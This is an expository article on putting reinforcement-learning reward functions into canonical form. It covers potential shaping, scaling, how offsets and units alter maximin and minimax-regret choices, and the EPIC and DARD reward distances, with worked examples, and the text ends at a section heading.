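# Putting reward functions in canonical form before comparing them, and before taking a worst case over them

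## Reward functions that rank policies alike but differ in their worst case

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total reward. A reward function assigns a number to every step the agent can take. People write some reward functions by hand and use algorithms to estimate others from demonstrations or human judgements. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, and that even infinite data would not distinguish between them.

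A designer who is unsure which reward function is right can keep a set of candidates and look for behaviour that does tolerably under all of them. One common rule, maximin, chooses the behaviour whose lowest score over the candidates is highest. To apply it, the designer has to compare scores under different candidates. Celsius and Fahrenheit order all temperatures alike, but taking the smallest number from a list that mixes the two scales is not a reliable way to find the coldest city. Reward functions also have an arbitrary zero and unit. Changing these doesn't affect the behaviour of an agent that maximizes a single reward function, but it can change which behaviour is best in the worst case over several.

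### Policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. An initial distribution gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s') to each transition, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

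A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state it gives a probability to each action. An agent that follows a policy from a starting state s0 produces a trajectory s0, a0, s1, a1 and so on, with the discounted sum of rewards

R(s0, a0, s1) + γR(s1, a1, s2) + γ²R(s2, a2, s3) + …

The return of the policy, J(π), is the expected value of this sum over the random starting state, the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. Ranking policies under a reward function means ordering them by J, and an optimal policy has the highest J.

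Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a policy by its visitation frequencies, which give, for each state and action, the total discounted probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action. The policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the frequency. Doubling all rewards therefore doubles every return, and an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies gets the average of their returns.

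### Three changes that leave the ranking alone

Reward shaping began as a way to help agents learn. An agent that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a very long time, so designers add small rewards for progress. These additions can backfire. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the failure with a row of states in which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 to each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, the agent therefore does better by moving back and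 forth forever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of addition that avoids this. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and add to each transition the reward

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. In Klassen's row, with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, shaping adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back, so the total reward for a round trip is still −2. Ng and his co-authors proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP. They also proved that any other additive change may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the MDP.

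Positive scaling is simpler. It multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, which multiplies every return by that constant and reorders nothing.

The remaining change, S'-redistribution, comes from Skalse and colleagues. It alters rewards across next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and earns a reward of 4 in both. Changing the rewards to 8 and 0 leaves the expectation at 4. Since the return depends on the rewards only through these expectations, no policy's return changes. Rewards on transitions that never happen can take any value. But the change is harmless only for the given transition function. If the probabilities become 90 and 10 per cent, the rewards of 8 and 0 average 7.2 instead of 4. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) wanted comparisons that hold in unseen environments,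 so *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* counts two reward functions as equivalent only if they differ by shaping and positive scaling.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) covers the case of a fixed MDP with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state. It proves that two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution, applied in any order, turn one into the other. The reachability condition excludes little, because states the agent cannot reach can simply be deleted, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out.

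"All policies" includes policies that randomize. Suppose one reward function assigns three options rewards of 0, 7 and 10, and another assigns them 0, 4 and 10. Both rank the options in the same order. But a coin toss between the worst and best options has an expected reward of 5 under both functions, which is less than the middle option's 7 under the first and more than its 4 under the second. The two functions therefore rank the policies differently, so by the theorem no combination of the three changes turns one into the other.

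Sharing the same optimal policies is a weaker relation than ranking all policies alike, and Skalse and Abate treat it separately. Reward functions that assign three options 10, 7, 0 and 10, 2, 5 both rank the first option highest but disagree about the order of the other two. That may be enough for someone who plans to maximize a single reward function, but it is not enough for a worst-case planner. The cautious choice is often a policy that is optimal under none of the candidate reward functions, so it depends on how they rank the policies below the top.

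### Why shaping moves every return by the same amount

Write out what potential shaping adds to the discounted sum of a trajectory:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The γΦ(s1) in the opening bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s1) in the next one, γ²Φ(s2) cancels one bracket further on, and the sum collapses like a telescope. After T steps two terms survive, γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0). If the potential is bounded, as it must be with finitely many states, the surviving term in s_T shrinks to nothing as T grows, because γ is below 1. What remains is −Φ(s0). Averaging over starting states gives, for the return J' under the shaped reward,

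J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s0)].

The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so the added term, the offset, is the same constant for all policies. The shift holds for each trajectory, not only on average. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), all trajectories from a state s gain the same constant k exactly when the change is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −k.

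Episodes that end need one more condition. If an episode stops at step T, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish, and it depends on the final state, which the policy influences. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero at every terminal state.

Offsets can be large compared with the rewards that people look at. As Gleave and colleagues note, adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task is potential shaping with the same potential, c/(γ − 1), in every state. The offset is therefore c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step raises every return by 10. Current practice also produces large offsets unintentionally. To speed up training, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) learns a potential from a model's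 judgements about pairs of images. The potential lies between 0 and 0.9 in non-terminal states, and the reward for success is 1, so a fixed potential of this kind can lower every return by nearly the full reward for success. This does no harm there, because only one reward function is involved. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) makes use of the freedom to choose a potential by searching the shaped versions of a reward function for one that people can interpret more easily.

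A short argument shows why no fourth change exists. Suppose two reward functions order all policies alike, and set aside the case in which all policies tie. Returns are linear in the visitation frequencies, and the frequencies of all policies form a convex set, meaning that mixtures of its members stay inside it. Two linear functions that order every point of such a set alike can differ only in scale and level, so

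J2(π) = λJ1(π) + k

for some positive λ and some constant k. Now look at the difference F = R2 − λR1. Every policy earns exactly k under F, so no action in any state can be better than another. Call V(s) the expected discounted sum of F from state s onwards, which is the same whatever the agent does. For each action, V(s) equals the expected immediate F plus γ times the expected V(s'). Rearranging, the expected F is V(s) minus γ times the expected V(s'), and this is potential shaping with Φ = −V, up to S'-redistribution. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a closely related result: an added reward that preserves the optimal policies whatever reward function it joins is one under which all policies earn the same, so it can contribute nothing but a constant offset.

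The equation J2 = λJ1 + k is the useful form of the theorem for worst cases. Equivalent reward functions give the same returns except for the unit, which λ sets, and the zero point, which k sets.

### Maximin and regret

Given candidate reward functions R1, …, Rn with returns J1, …, Jn, maximin selects the policy π whose lowest return, min over i of Ji(π), is highest. Regan and Boutilier describe the same kind of problem as a game in which the decision maker chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the least favourable reward function.

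Regret measures something else. Under candidate Ri, the regret of π is the return lost by following π when a better policy was available:

regret_i(π) = (highest return of any policy under Ri) − Ji(π).

Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret over the candidate reward functions is smallest. Regan and Boutilier report that Savage suggested the criterion without endorsing it. They argue for it because maximin yields overly conservative policies, whereas regret penalizes a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy could have beaten it by more than δ, whichever candidate is correct.

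Both criteria are in current use. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) apply minimax regret to sets of MDPs that may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. They note that recent robust planning methods mostly use maximin.

### One decision, two candidates

A small MDP shows the problem. The agent starts in s0 and chooses among actions a, b and c. Each leads to its own absorbing state, where the agent stays forever and receives no further reward. Candidate R1 gives 10 for a, 7 for b and 0 for c. Candidate R2 gives 0 for a, 7 for b and 10 for c. All rewards arrive at the first step, so discounting has no effect and these numbers are the returns.

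Options a and c could each turn out to be worth 0. Option b is worth 7 either way. Maximin picks b, and most people would agree with that choice.

Suppose we shape R2 with a potential Φ that is zero in the absorbing states and −10 in s0. Every option gains γ × 0 − (−10) = 10, so the rewards under R2 become 10, 17 and 20. Setting Φ(s0) = +10 would instead lower every reward by 10.

| Version of R2 | Returns of a, b, c under R2 | Lowest return of a, b, c over R1 and R2 | Maximin choice |
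|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 7, 10 | 0, 7, 0 | b |
| Φ(s0) = −10 | 10, 17, 20 | 10, 7, 0 | a |
| Φ(s0) = +10 | −10, −3, 0 | −10, −3, 0 | c |

All three versions of R2 rank c above b and b above a, with the same gaps between them, so an agent that maximized R2 alone would behave identically under each. But the designer can make maximin choose any of the three options by changing a potential that doesn't affect R2's ranking.

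As the table shows, when returns under R2 are high enough, every option's return under R2 is at least its return under R1, so maximin just maximizes R1. When returns under R2 are low enough, the minimum always comes from R2, so maximin just maximizes R2. In both cases, maximin no longer compares the two candidate reward functions, which was the reason for using it.

An agent that must pick a single option still chooses b for any offset between −7 and +7, but if the agent may randomize, any nonzero offset changes which policy has the best worst case. Suppose shaping adds k to R2, with k between 0 and 10. An agent that chooses a with probability p and b otherwise earns 7 + 3p under R1 and 7 − 7p + k under R2. The lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = k/10, so an offset of 1 puts a tenth of the probability on a, and an offset of 5 puts half of it there. Negative offsets shift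 probability to c in the same way. R2 ranks policies the same way whatever the offset, so its ranking can't show that the original numbers are the right ones.

### The unit matters too

Suppose the two candidates have the same zero, and multiply the original R2 by 10, so that its rewards are 0, 70 and 100. If the agent must choose a single option, b is still the maximin choice, with a lowest return of 7, but the answer changes if the agent can choose at random between options. Choosing a with probability p and b otherwise yields 7 + 3p under R1 and 70 − 70p under R2. These are equal at p = 63/73, so the maximin policy chooses a about 86 per cent of the time and b the rest. Its lowest return is about 9.6.

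Dividing R2 by 10 instead makes it pay 0, 0.7 and 1. Returns under R2 are now on the smaller scale, so maximin puts about 86 per cent of the probability on c and the rest on b. Each candidate still ranks all policies, including randomized ones, as it did before. With equal units, maximin would choose b alone.

The best single option stayed the same under scaling only because options a and c each score 0 under one candidate, and multiplying 0 by 10 leaves it at 0. Adding 1 to every return under both candidates changes no maximin choice by itself, because all the returns rise by the same amount. R1 then gives 11, 8 and 1 for a, b and c, and R2 gives 1, 8 and 11. Multiplying this R2 by 10 gives 10, 80 and 110. The lowest returns are now 10 for a, 8 for b and 1 for c, so maximin picks a even without mixing. The effect of a change of unit therefore depends on where the zero lies, and if only one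 of the two is fixed, the other can still change the choice.

### Regret cancels the offset and keeps the unit

Regret is the highest return minus the chosen policy's return, both under the same candidate reward function. If shaping adds k to all returns under R2, it adds k to both terms, so the regret doesn't change. In the example, the regrets of a, b and c are 0, 3 and 10 under R1, and 10, 3 and 0 under R2. Option b is best because its largest regret is 3, while the largest regret for a and c is 10. The choice of potential on s0 doesn't affect any of these numbers.

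Minimax regret can also be viewed as maximin with a particular choice of zero. Klassen observes that shaping with a potential equal to each state's optimal value brings the optimal return down to 0. If every candidate is shaped this way, each policy's return becomes minus its regret. The three policies' returns are then 0, −3 and −10 under R1 and −10, −3 and 0 under R2, so ordinary maximin picks b. Other zeros, such as the return of a fixed reference policy under each candidate, would cancel offsets equally well but could lead to a different choice. Setting the best achievable return to 0 under every candidate is therefore a convention, though a natural one.

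It has no such convention for the unit. Multiplying R2 by a constant multiplies the regrets under R2 by the same constant.

| R2 multiplied by | Largest regret of a, b, c | Best single option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 3, 10 | b |
| 10 | 100, 30, 10 | c |
| 0.1 | 1, 3, 10 | a |

Option b keeps its place only while the multiplier lies between 0.3 and about 3.3. Enlarging R2 moved the maximin mixture towards a, the best option under R1, because returns under R2 were no longer the low ones. The same enlargement moves minimax regret towards c, the best option under R2, because losses under R2 are now the large ones. A designer who scaled up a candidate reward function to give it more weight would therefore succeed under minimax regret but achieve the opposite under maximin.

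Policies can also randomize between actions, but the best mix still depends on how the reward functions are scaled. With R2 multiplied by 10, a policy that takes c about 73 per cent of the time and b otherwise has a largest regret of about 8.1, compared with 10 for always taking c. Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, mainly to keep the computation exact and finite, and they acknowledge that randomized policies might do better on some problems.

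Worst-case planning is still meaningful when the candidate reward functions share a zero and a unit, as they do in the main setting that Regan and Boutilier study. The uncertainty there is about one user's rewards. The candidates are all the reward functions that respect an upper and a lower bound for each state and action, and the user narrows the bounds by answering whether a given reward is at least some number b. All the candidates are therefore on the scale used in the questions. Regan and Boutilier also mention sets of candidates that arise from watching a user's behaviour, and the case for worst-case planning is much weaker for those. If the behaviour is optimal under one reward function, it is also optimal under every shaped and rescaled version, so observing it cannot show which version is right.

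Taking the worst case over every equivalent version of each candidate does not help a planner choose a policy. Shaping can lower a candidate's returns by any amount, so every policy's lowest return over a full class of equivalent reward functions is minus infinity. Scaling can enlarge any positive regret without limit, and each of the three options in the example has positive regret under R1 or R2, so all three have unbounded worst-case regret. Regan and Boutilier avoid this by assuming that their set of reward functions is bounded. This assumption is harmless when the bounds come from a user's answers, but otherwise the bounds are arbitrary. A planner who learns only rankings has to select one version of each candidate before taking a minimum. Canonical forms, such as the one Gleave and colleagues built to measure distances between reward functions, are rules for making that selection.

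## EPIC: removing shaping without knowing the environment

Gleave and colleagues built their canonical form to measure how close a learned reward function comes to the true one, rather than for worst-case planning. The usual test is the rollout method, which involves training a policy to maximize the learned reward and then looking at the trajectories, or rollouts, that it produces. This is slow because every test requires a full round of reinforcement learning. It can also give a false negative, when the reward function is right but the learning algorithm fails to maximize it, or a false positive, when the policy behaves well although the reward function is wrong. Many reward functions lead to the same good behaviour in one environment, but only a few of them match what the user wants. The rest may fail as soon as the starting states or the transitions change.

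Their small example of a false positive is a 3 × 3 grid with two reward functions, Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, the two have the same optimal policies, so comparing rollouts doesn't distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, the optimal policy for Cliff, unlike the one for Path, takes a detour along the top row, where the penalty is 1, to avoid the risk of falling into the cliff, where the penalty is 4.

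Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, compares reward functions directly, without training a policy. It first converts each reward function to a canonical form that shaping doesn't change. It then computes the correlation between the two forms, a measure that positive scaling doesn't change. Neither step requires knowing the transition function.

### What the canonical form cancels

The user picks a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions. Draw two states S and S' independently from D_S, and an action A from D_A. The canonical form of R is

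C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

The expectation averages over the variables written in capital letters and holds s, a and s' fixed. It gives weight to transitions that are impossible in the current environment. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because another environment might allow those transitions.

An abbreviation makes the formula easier to read. Write m(s) for E[R(s, A, S')], the mean reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and M for the average of m over all states. Then

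C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

Shaping R with a potential Φ whose average over D_S is F adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term and changes the mean reward m(s) by γF − Φ(s). Subtracting m(s) therefore cancels the −Φ(s), and adding γm(s') cancels the γΦ(s'), which leaves the constant γ²F − γF. The average M changes by γF − F, so the last term contributes γF − γ²F and cancels this constant. This last cancellation works only because S and S' have the same distribution. Shaping therefore leaves C(R) unchanged.

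The formula also preserves the ranking of policies, because it adds only potential shaping to R. The term γm(s') − m(s) is shaping with potential m, and −γM is shaping with a constant potential. The ranking is preserved in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

In slides for a talk on the method, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical reward as the shaped version of R for which the mean reward for leaving any state is zero. No other shaped version has this property. Two versions that had it would differ by a shaping term whose mean, γF − Φ(s), is zero in every state s, where F is the mean of the potential Φ over next states. Φ would then be a constant equal to γ times itself, which must be zero when γ is below 1.

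### A calculation with two states

Take two states, x and y, and a single action. Let γ be 0.5, sample both states with equal probability, and give a reward of 1 for moving from x to y and 0 for everything else. The mean reward for leaving x is 0.5, the mean reward for leaving y is 0, and the average of the two is 0.25. For the move from x to y the canonical value is

1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

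The other three values follow in the same way. Then shape the reward with Φ(x) = 2 and Φ(y) = 0. The mean reward for leaving x becomes −1, the mean for leaving y becomes 0.5, and their average becomes −0.25. The same move now gives

−1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

| Transition | Reward | Canonical value | Shaping added | Shaped reward | Canonical value after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
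| x to x | 0 | −0.375 | −1 | −1 | −0.375 |
| x to y | 1 | 0.375 | −2 | −1 | 0.375 |
| y to x | 0 | 0.125 | +1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| y to y | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward is negative for the one move that originally earned a reward and positive for the move back. The canonical values of the original and shaped rewards are still the same in all four rows, and the two values for leaving each state add up to zero.

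These numbers depend on how the user samples states. If x has a probability of three quarters instead of a half, the canonical values become about −0.22, 0.66, 0.03 and −0.09. Each choice of D_S and D_A gives a different canonical form, so a comparison has to use the same D_S and D_A for both reward functions.

Gleave and colleagues also worked out how far an error in a single reward can spread. If the reward for one transition, from state u to state v by action b, rises by λ, the shaping that the formula adds changes by at most

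λ(1 + γD_S(u)) D_A(b) D_S(v).

In the two-state case, introducing the reward of 1 changes the added shaping by 1.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is the gap between 1 and 0.375. Transitions have more influence the more often the user samples them. The EPIC paper therefore recommends broad distributions, so that no single reward matters much.

### From canonical rewards to a distance

Shaping is now gone, but scale remains: doubling R doubles C(R). EPIC deals with this through the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. It is 1 when one quantity is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, −1 when the multiple is negative, and 0 when there is no linear relation at all. The Pearson distance is

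√((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for perfect correlation, through about 0.71 for none, to 1 for perfect opposition. To get the EPIC distance between two reward functions, draw transitions from a coverage distribution D and take the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards on those transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, a 2025 paper on a successor to EPIC, sums up the result as invariance to scale, shift and shaping.

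A second reward function in the two-state example gives 1 for moving from y to x and 0 for everything else. The raw reward functions have a correlation of −1/3 because they never reward the same move. Their canonical forms have a correlation of 0.6 and a distance of about 0.45. The canonical forms are closer because an agent that moves from x to y must return to x before it can make that move again, so rewarding the move to y is much like rewarding the move back. At γ = 0.99, where a delay of one step hardly matters, the distance falls to about 0.01.

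EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but two different reward functions can be at distance zero. Gleave and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality helps when the true reward takes a lot of effort to query. A benchmark designer can build a single proxy within distance ε of the true reward, then compare any number of learned rewards with the proxy, and each measured distance will be off by at most ε.

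### Mean zero and unit variance

The canonical reward has mean zero over all transitions if the coverage distribution draws the state, action and next state independently and uniformly, and D_S and D_A are also uniform. This is because the mean canonical reward for leaving each state is zero. Unless the canonical reward is zero everywhere, dividing it by its standard deviation gives a reward with a standard zero and scale, with mean zero and variance one. In the first two-state example, the variance is (0.375² + 0.375² + 0.125² + 0.125²)/4, or about 0.078. The standard deviation is about 0.28, and the standardized rewards are −1.34, 1.34, 0.45 and −0.45.

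Under this sampling, the EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the two standardized rewards. However, the zero and the unit are both defined by rewards on sampled transitions, so they do not determine which policies have a return of zero in an actual environment.

The canonical reward's mean of zero doesn't require uniform probabilities, but it does require independence and the same D_S and D_A in both steps. If the coverage distribution contains only the moves from x to y and from y to x, the canonical values there are 0.375 and 0.125, with a mean of 0.25. The Pearson distance subtracts the mean, so it is still unaffected by shaping and scale. But Skalse and colleagues warn that using one distribution for the canonical form and another for the Pearson distance breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. This matters in practice because most of the EPIC experiments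 draw their coverage from rollouts, in which the next state depends heavily on the current one.

### How much an optimal policy can lose

The main theorem turns a distance between rewards into a limit on regret. Suppose R_A is the true reward function and R_B the learned one, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. An agent that follows an optimal policy for R_B instead of one for R_A loses, as measured by R_A, at most

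16 K ‖R_A‖ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward under the coverage distribution D. The constant K measures how well D covers the two optimal policies' transitions. At every time step, the probability of each transition under either policy must be at most K times its probability under D. If D leaves out a transition that one of the policies uses, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. If D is uniform, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, whatever the transition function, so the guarantee extends to unseen environments.

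The factor of 16 is the product of 2, 2 and 4, which come from three steps in the proof. First, the average absolute gap between the standardized rewards is at most twice the EPIC distance. Second, a policy's returns under the two standardized rewards differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times that average gap, and the regret can be twice as large because the optimal returns under the two rewards may also differ by that much. Third, undoing the standardization multiplies the result by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R_A‖.

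The bound is very loose at practical distances. In a grid with nine cells and five actions, K can be as high as 405 under uniform coverage. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then 648,000 times the product of ‖R_A‖ and the distance. If every reward is either 1 or −1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, so the theorem adds information only when the distance is below about 0.0003. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does.

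The guarantee needs an extra assumption in continuous environments. A policy there may visit only a set of transitions that a random draw from D almost never lands in, so changing the rewards on that set would change the regret but not the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by requiring rewards to change gradually between neighbouring transitions. Skalse and colleagues object to the form of the guarantee even in finite environments, because it bounds the loss relative to the size of the rewards rather than the range of returns that policies can achieve.

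No distance that ignores the transition function can give the opposite guarantee, that distant reward functions always lead to a large regret. Such a distance is the same in every environment for a given pair of reward functions. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart under EPIC, yet on the grid without slipping an optimal policy for one is optimal for the other, so the regret is zero. Any positive lower bound on the regret would be false there, but a distance of zero would miss the difference that matters on the slippery grid. Similarly, if actions have no effect and rewards depend only on the state, all policies tie, and the regret is zero however much the reward functions differ. A large EPIC distance therefore means that a reward function may fail in some environment, though it may still work well in the one at hand.

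### Two simpler alternatives

There was no established method of comparing reward functions directly, so Gleave and colleagues devised two baselines. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) takes the Pearson distance between the returns that two reward functions assign to the same sample of trajectories. Shaping shifts each return by an amount that depends on the starting state, so ERC is unaffected by shaping only if all the trajectories start in the same state. When starting states vary, a large potential that differs between them can dominate the returns. Shaping both reward functions with that potential pushes the correlation towards 1, and shaping them with opposite potentials pushes it towards −1. ERC can therefore give almost any distance between two reward functions, depending on how they are shaped.

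Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) handles shaping by searching all shaped and rescaled versions of one reward function for the version closest to the other. It then divides that distance by the distance from an all-zero reward to the other function. Searching over versions of both functions would be useless, because scaling can shrink any reward function towards zero and every pair would end up at distance zero. Searching over versions of only one makes the result asymmetric. Suppose, for example, that there are two states the agent can never leave and no discounting, so shaping has no effect. If one reward function assigns 0 and 2 to the two states and the other assigns 1 to both, NPEC based on average absolute differences is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. Outside small problems, the search relies on gradient descent over a neural network that represents the potential,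 and it may not reach the true minimum.

### Approximation error and running time

The first experiments compared hand-written reward functions whose relationships the researchers already knew. In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. One reward function gives a reward of 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin, and another is a shaped version of it. A third is the negative of the distance from the origin. Some versions add a penalty for strong acceleration. The coverage distribution came from an agent acting at random.

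EPIC put the equivalent pairs less than 0.001 apart. For one such pair, where the correct distance is 0, NPEC gave 0.58 because its search failed to converge. ERC gave 0.56 because of the random starting positions, an error that wouldn't shrink with more data.

EPIC also took less time than the other methods for 25 comparisons in PointMass. A quick version with 4,096 samples for each of its two averages took 17 seconds, and its widest 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.02. The full version, with 32,768 samples for each and 30 repetitions, took just under two hours. NPEC took more than eight hours for three repetitions, with intervals up to 0.32 wide. The researchers estimated that training policies for the rollout method would take about four hours, based on 16 minutes for a single policy.

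ERC distinguished between some reward functions better than EPIC did in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each reward function encourages running or backflipping, either forwards or backwards. EPIC placed every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, the distance between uncorrelated rewards. ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards encouraged the same direction of travel. The hand-written rewards in Hopper all have similar shaping, so ERC's main weakness did not show there.

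### Coverage and trained policies

The more demanding tests used PointMaze, in which an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers used the known true reward function to generate training data for four learned reward functions. One was fitted by regression on reward labels and another from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function alongside a policy, called the generator, that imitates an expert. One AIRL reward depended only on states and the other on states and actions.

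They measured each reward function's distance from the true one under three coverage distributions: rollouts of a random policy, rollouts of an expert, and rollouts of a mixture that switched between the two with 5 per cent probability at each step. Then they trained nine new policies on each reward function and scored them by the true reward. They did this in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved, where policies from the first maze run straight into the wall.

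| Reward function | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, expert coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
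| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranks the four learned reward functions in the same order in all three distance columns, and no distance changes by as much as a factor of two. The baselines are less stable. Under random coverage, NPEC puts the states-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from comparisons, but under expert coverage the ratio is only about 2. The same ratio for ERC falls from 22 to about 1.5.

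The distances also separate the reward functions that train good policies from those that don't, even in the altered maze. This supports a coarse distinction between two groups but gives little evidence about finer differences. In the altered maze, policies trained on comparisons scored better than policies trained on the true reward, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. No policy can outscore an optimal one, so training on the true reward must have fallen short of the optimum. Return after training is therefore an imperfect way to judge a reward distance, for the same reason that the rollout method produces false negatives.

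Judging the AIRL reward functions by their generator policies would have given a false positive. The two generator policies scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the same reward functions scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were probably reasonable on the transitions the generators made and poor elsewhere.

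Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the reward function in the last row of the table, to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward except near one distant state, where the reward is higher than at the goal. A random agent rarely reaches that state and an expert has no reason to go there, so under random or expert coverage Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned reward functions, even though policies trained on it are among the worst. Under the mixture, the agent gets around the wall and then strays from the goal, visiting the distant state often enough to raise Mirage's distance from the true reward to 0.397. Any method that tests a reward function only by querying it, including rollouts, will miss errors on transitions that never come up in testing.

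Very broad coverage has its own drawback. When the researchers drew states, actions and next states independently from the random agent's data, the distance for the regression reward rose from 0.036 to 0.128. When they drew them from generic distributions unrelated to the maze, it rose to 0.398, and the gaps between good and bad reward functions narrowed. Most of those transitions are physically impossible, like jumping through a wall, so the regression never had data on them. A realistic coverage distribution doesn't fully solve this, because the canonical form still pairs states with independently drawn next states. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a source of error in EPIC, since the method evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

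## DARD and SRRD: using only transitions that can happen

EPIC's use of impossible transitions does little harm when a person has written the reward function as a formula, because the formula gives a sensible value for any pair of states. Learned reward functions, usually neural networks, are less reliable on impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain no such transitions, so the network's output for them is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC uses that output to compute the canonical values of ordinary transitions.

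The paper's alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. Like EPIC, it transforms both reward functions and then takes the Pearson distance between the results. But it draws next states from a transition model T, which can be a simulator or a network trained to predict the next state.

### DARD's transformation

DARD replaces R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

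Here A is a random action, S' is a random next state after s, and S'' is a random next state after s'. The average of R(s, A, S') is the average reward for leaving s, and the average of R(s', A, S'') is the same for s'. EPIC subtracts and adds similar averages, but it includes jumps to any state, whereas DARD includes only transitions that are possible under the model.

The last term is the average reward for moving from a successor of s to a successor of s'. DARD draws these two successors separately, so the move between them may be impossible. Suppose an agent on a line of numbered cells can step left or right, and the transition goes from cell 0 to cell 1. The successors of cell 0 are −1 and 1, and those of cell 1 are 0 and 2. Three of the four combinations are ordinary steps, but the fourth is an impossible jump from −1 to 2. The DARD paper acknowledges this flaw and argues that such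 jumps are still much closer to real transitions than the ones EPIC uses.

The last term is needed to remove shaping. Shaping R with a potential Φ changes the sum of the first three terms by γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γE[Φ(S')]. It changes the average inside the last term by γE[Φ(S'')] − E[Φ(S')], and multiplying this by −γ cancels the change in the first three. This holds for any T, so a poor transition model can't make two shaped versions of a reward function look different. A poor model can still hide a real difference, though. If a model of road traffic never predicts a collision, the DARD distance between two reward functions that disagree only about collisions may be zero, unless the coverage data contain collisions.

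### Moving balls and a robot arm

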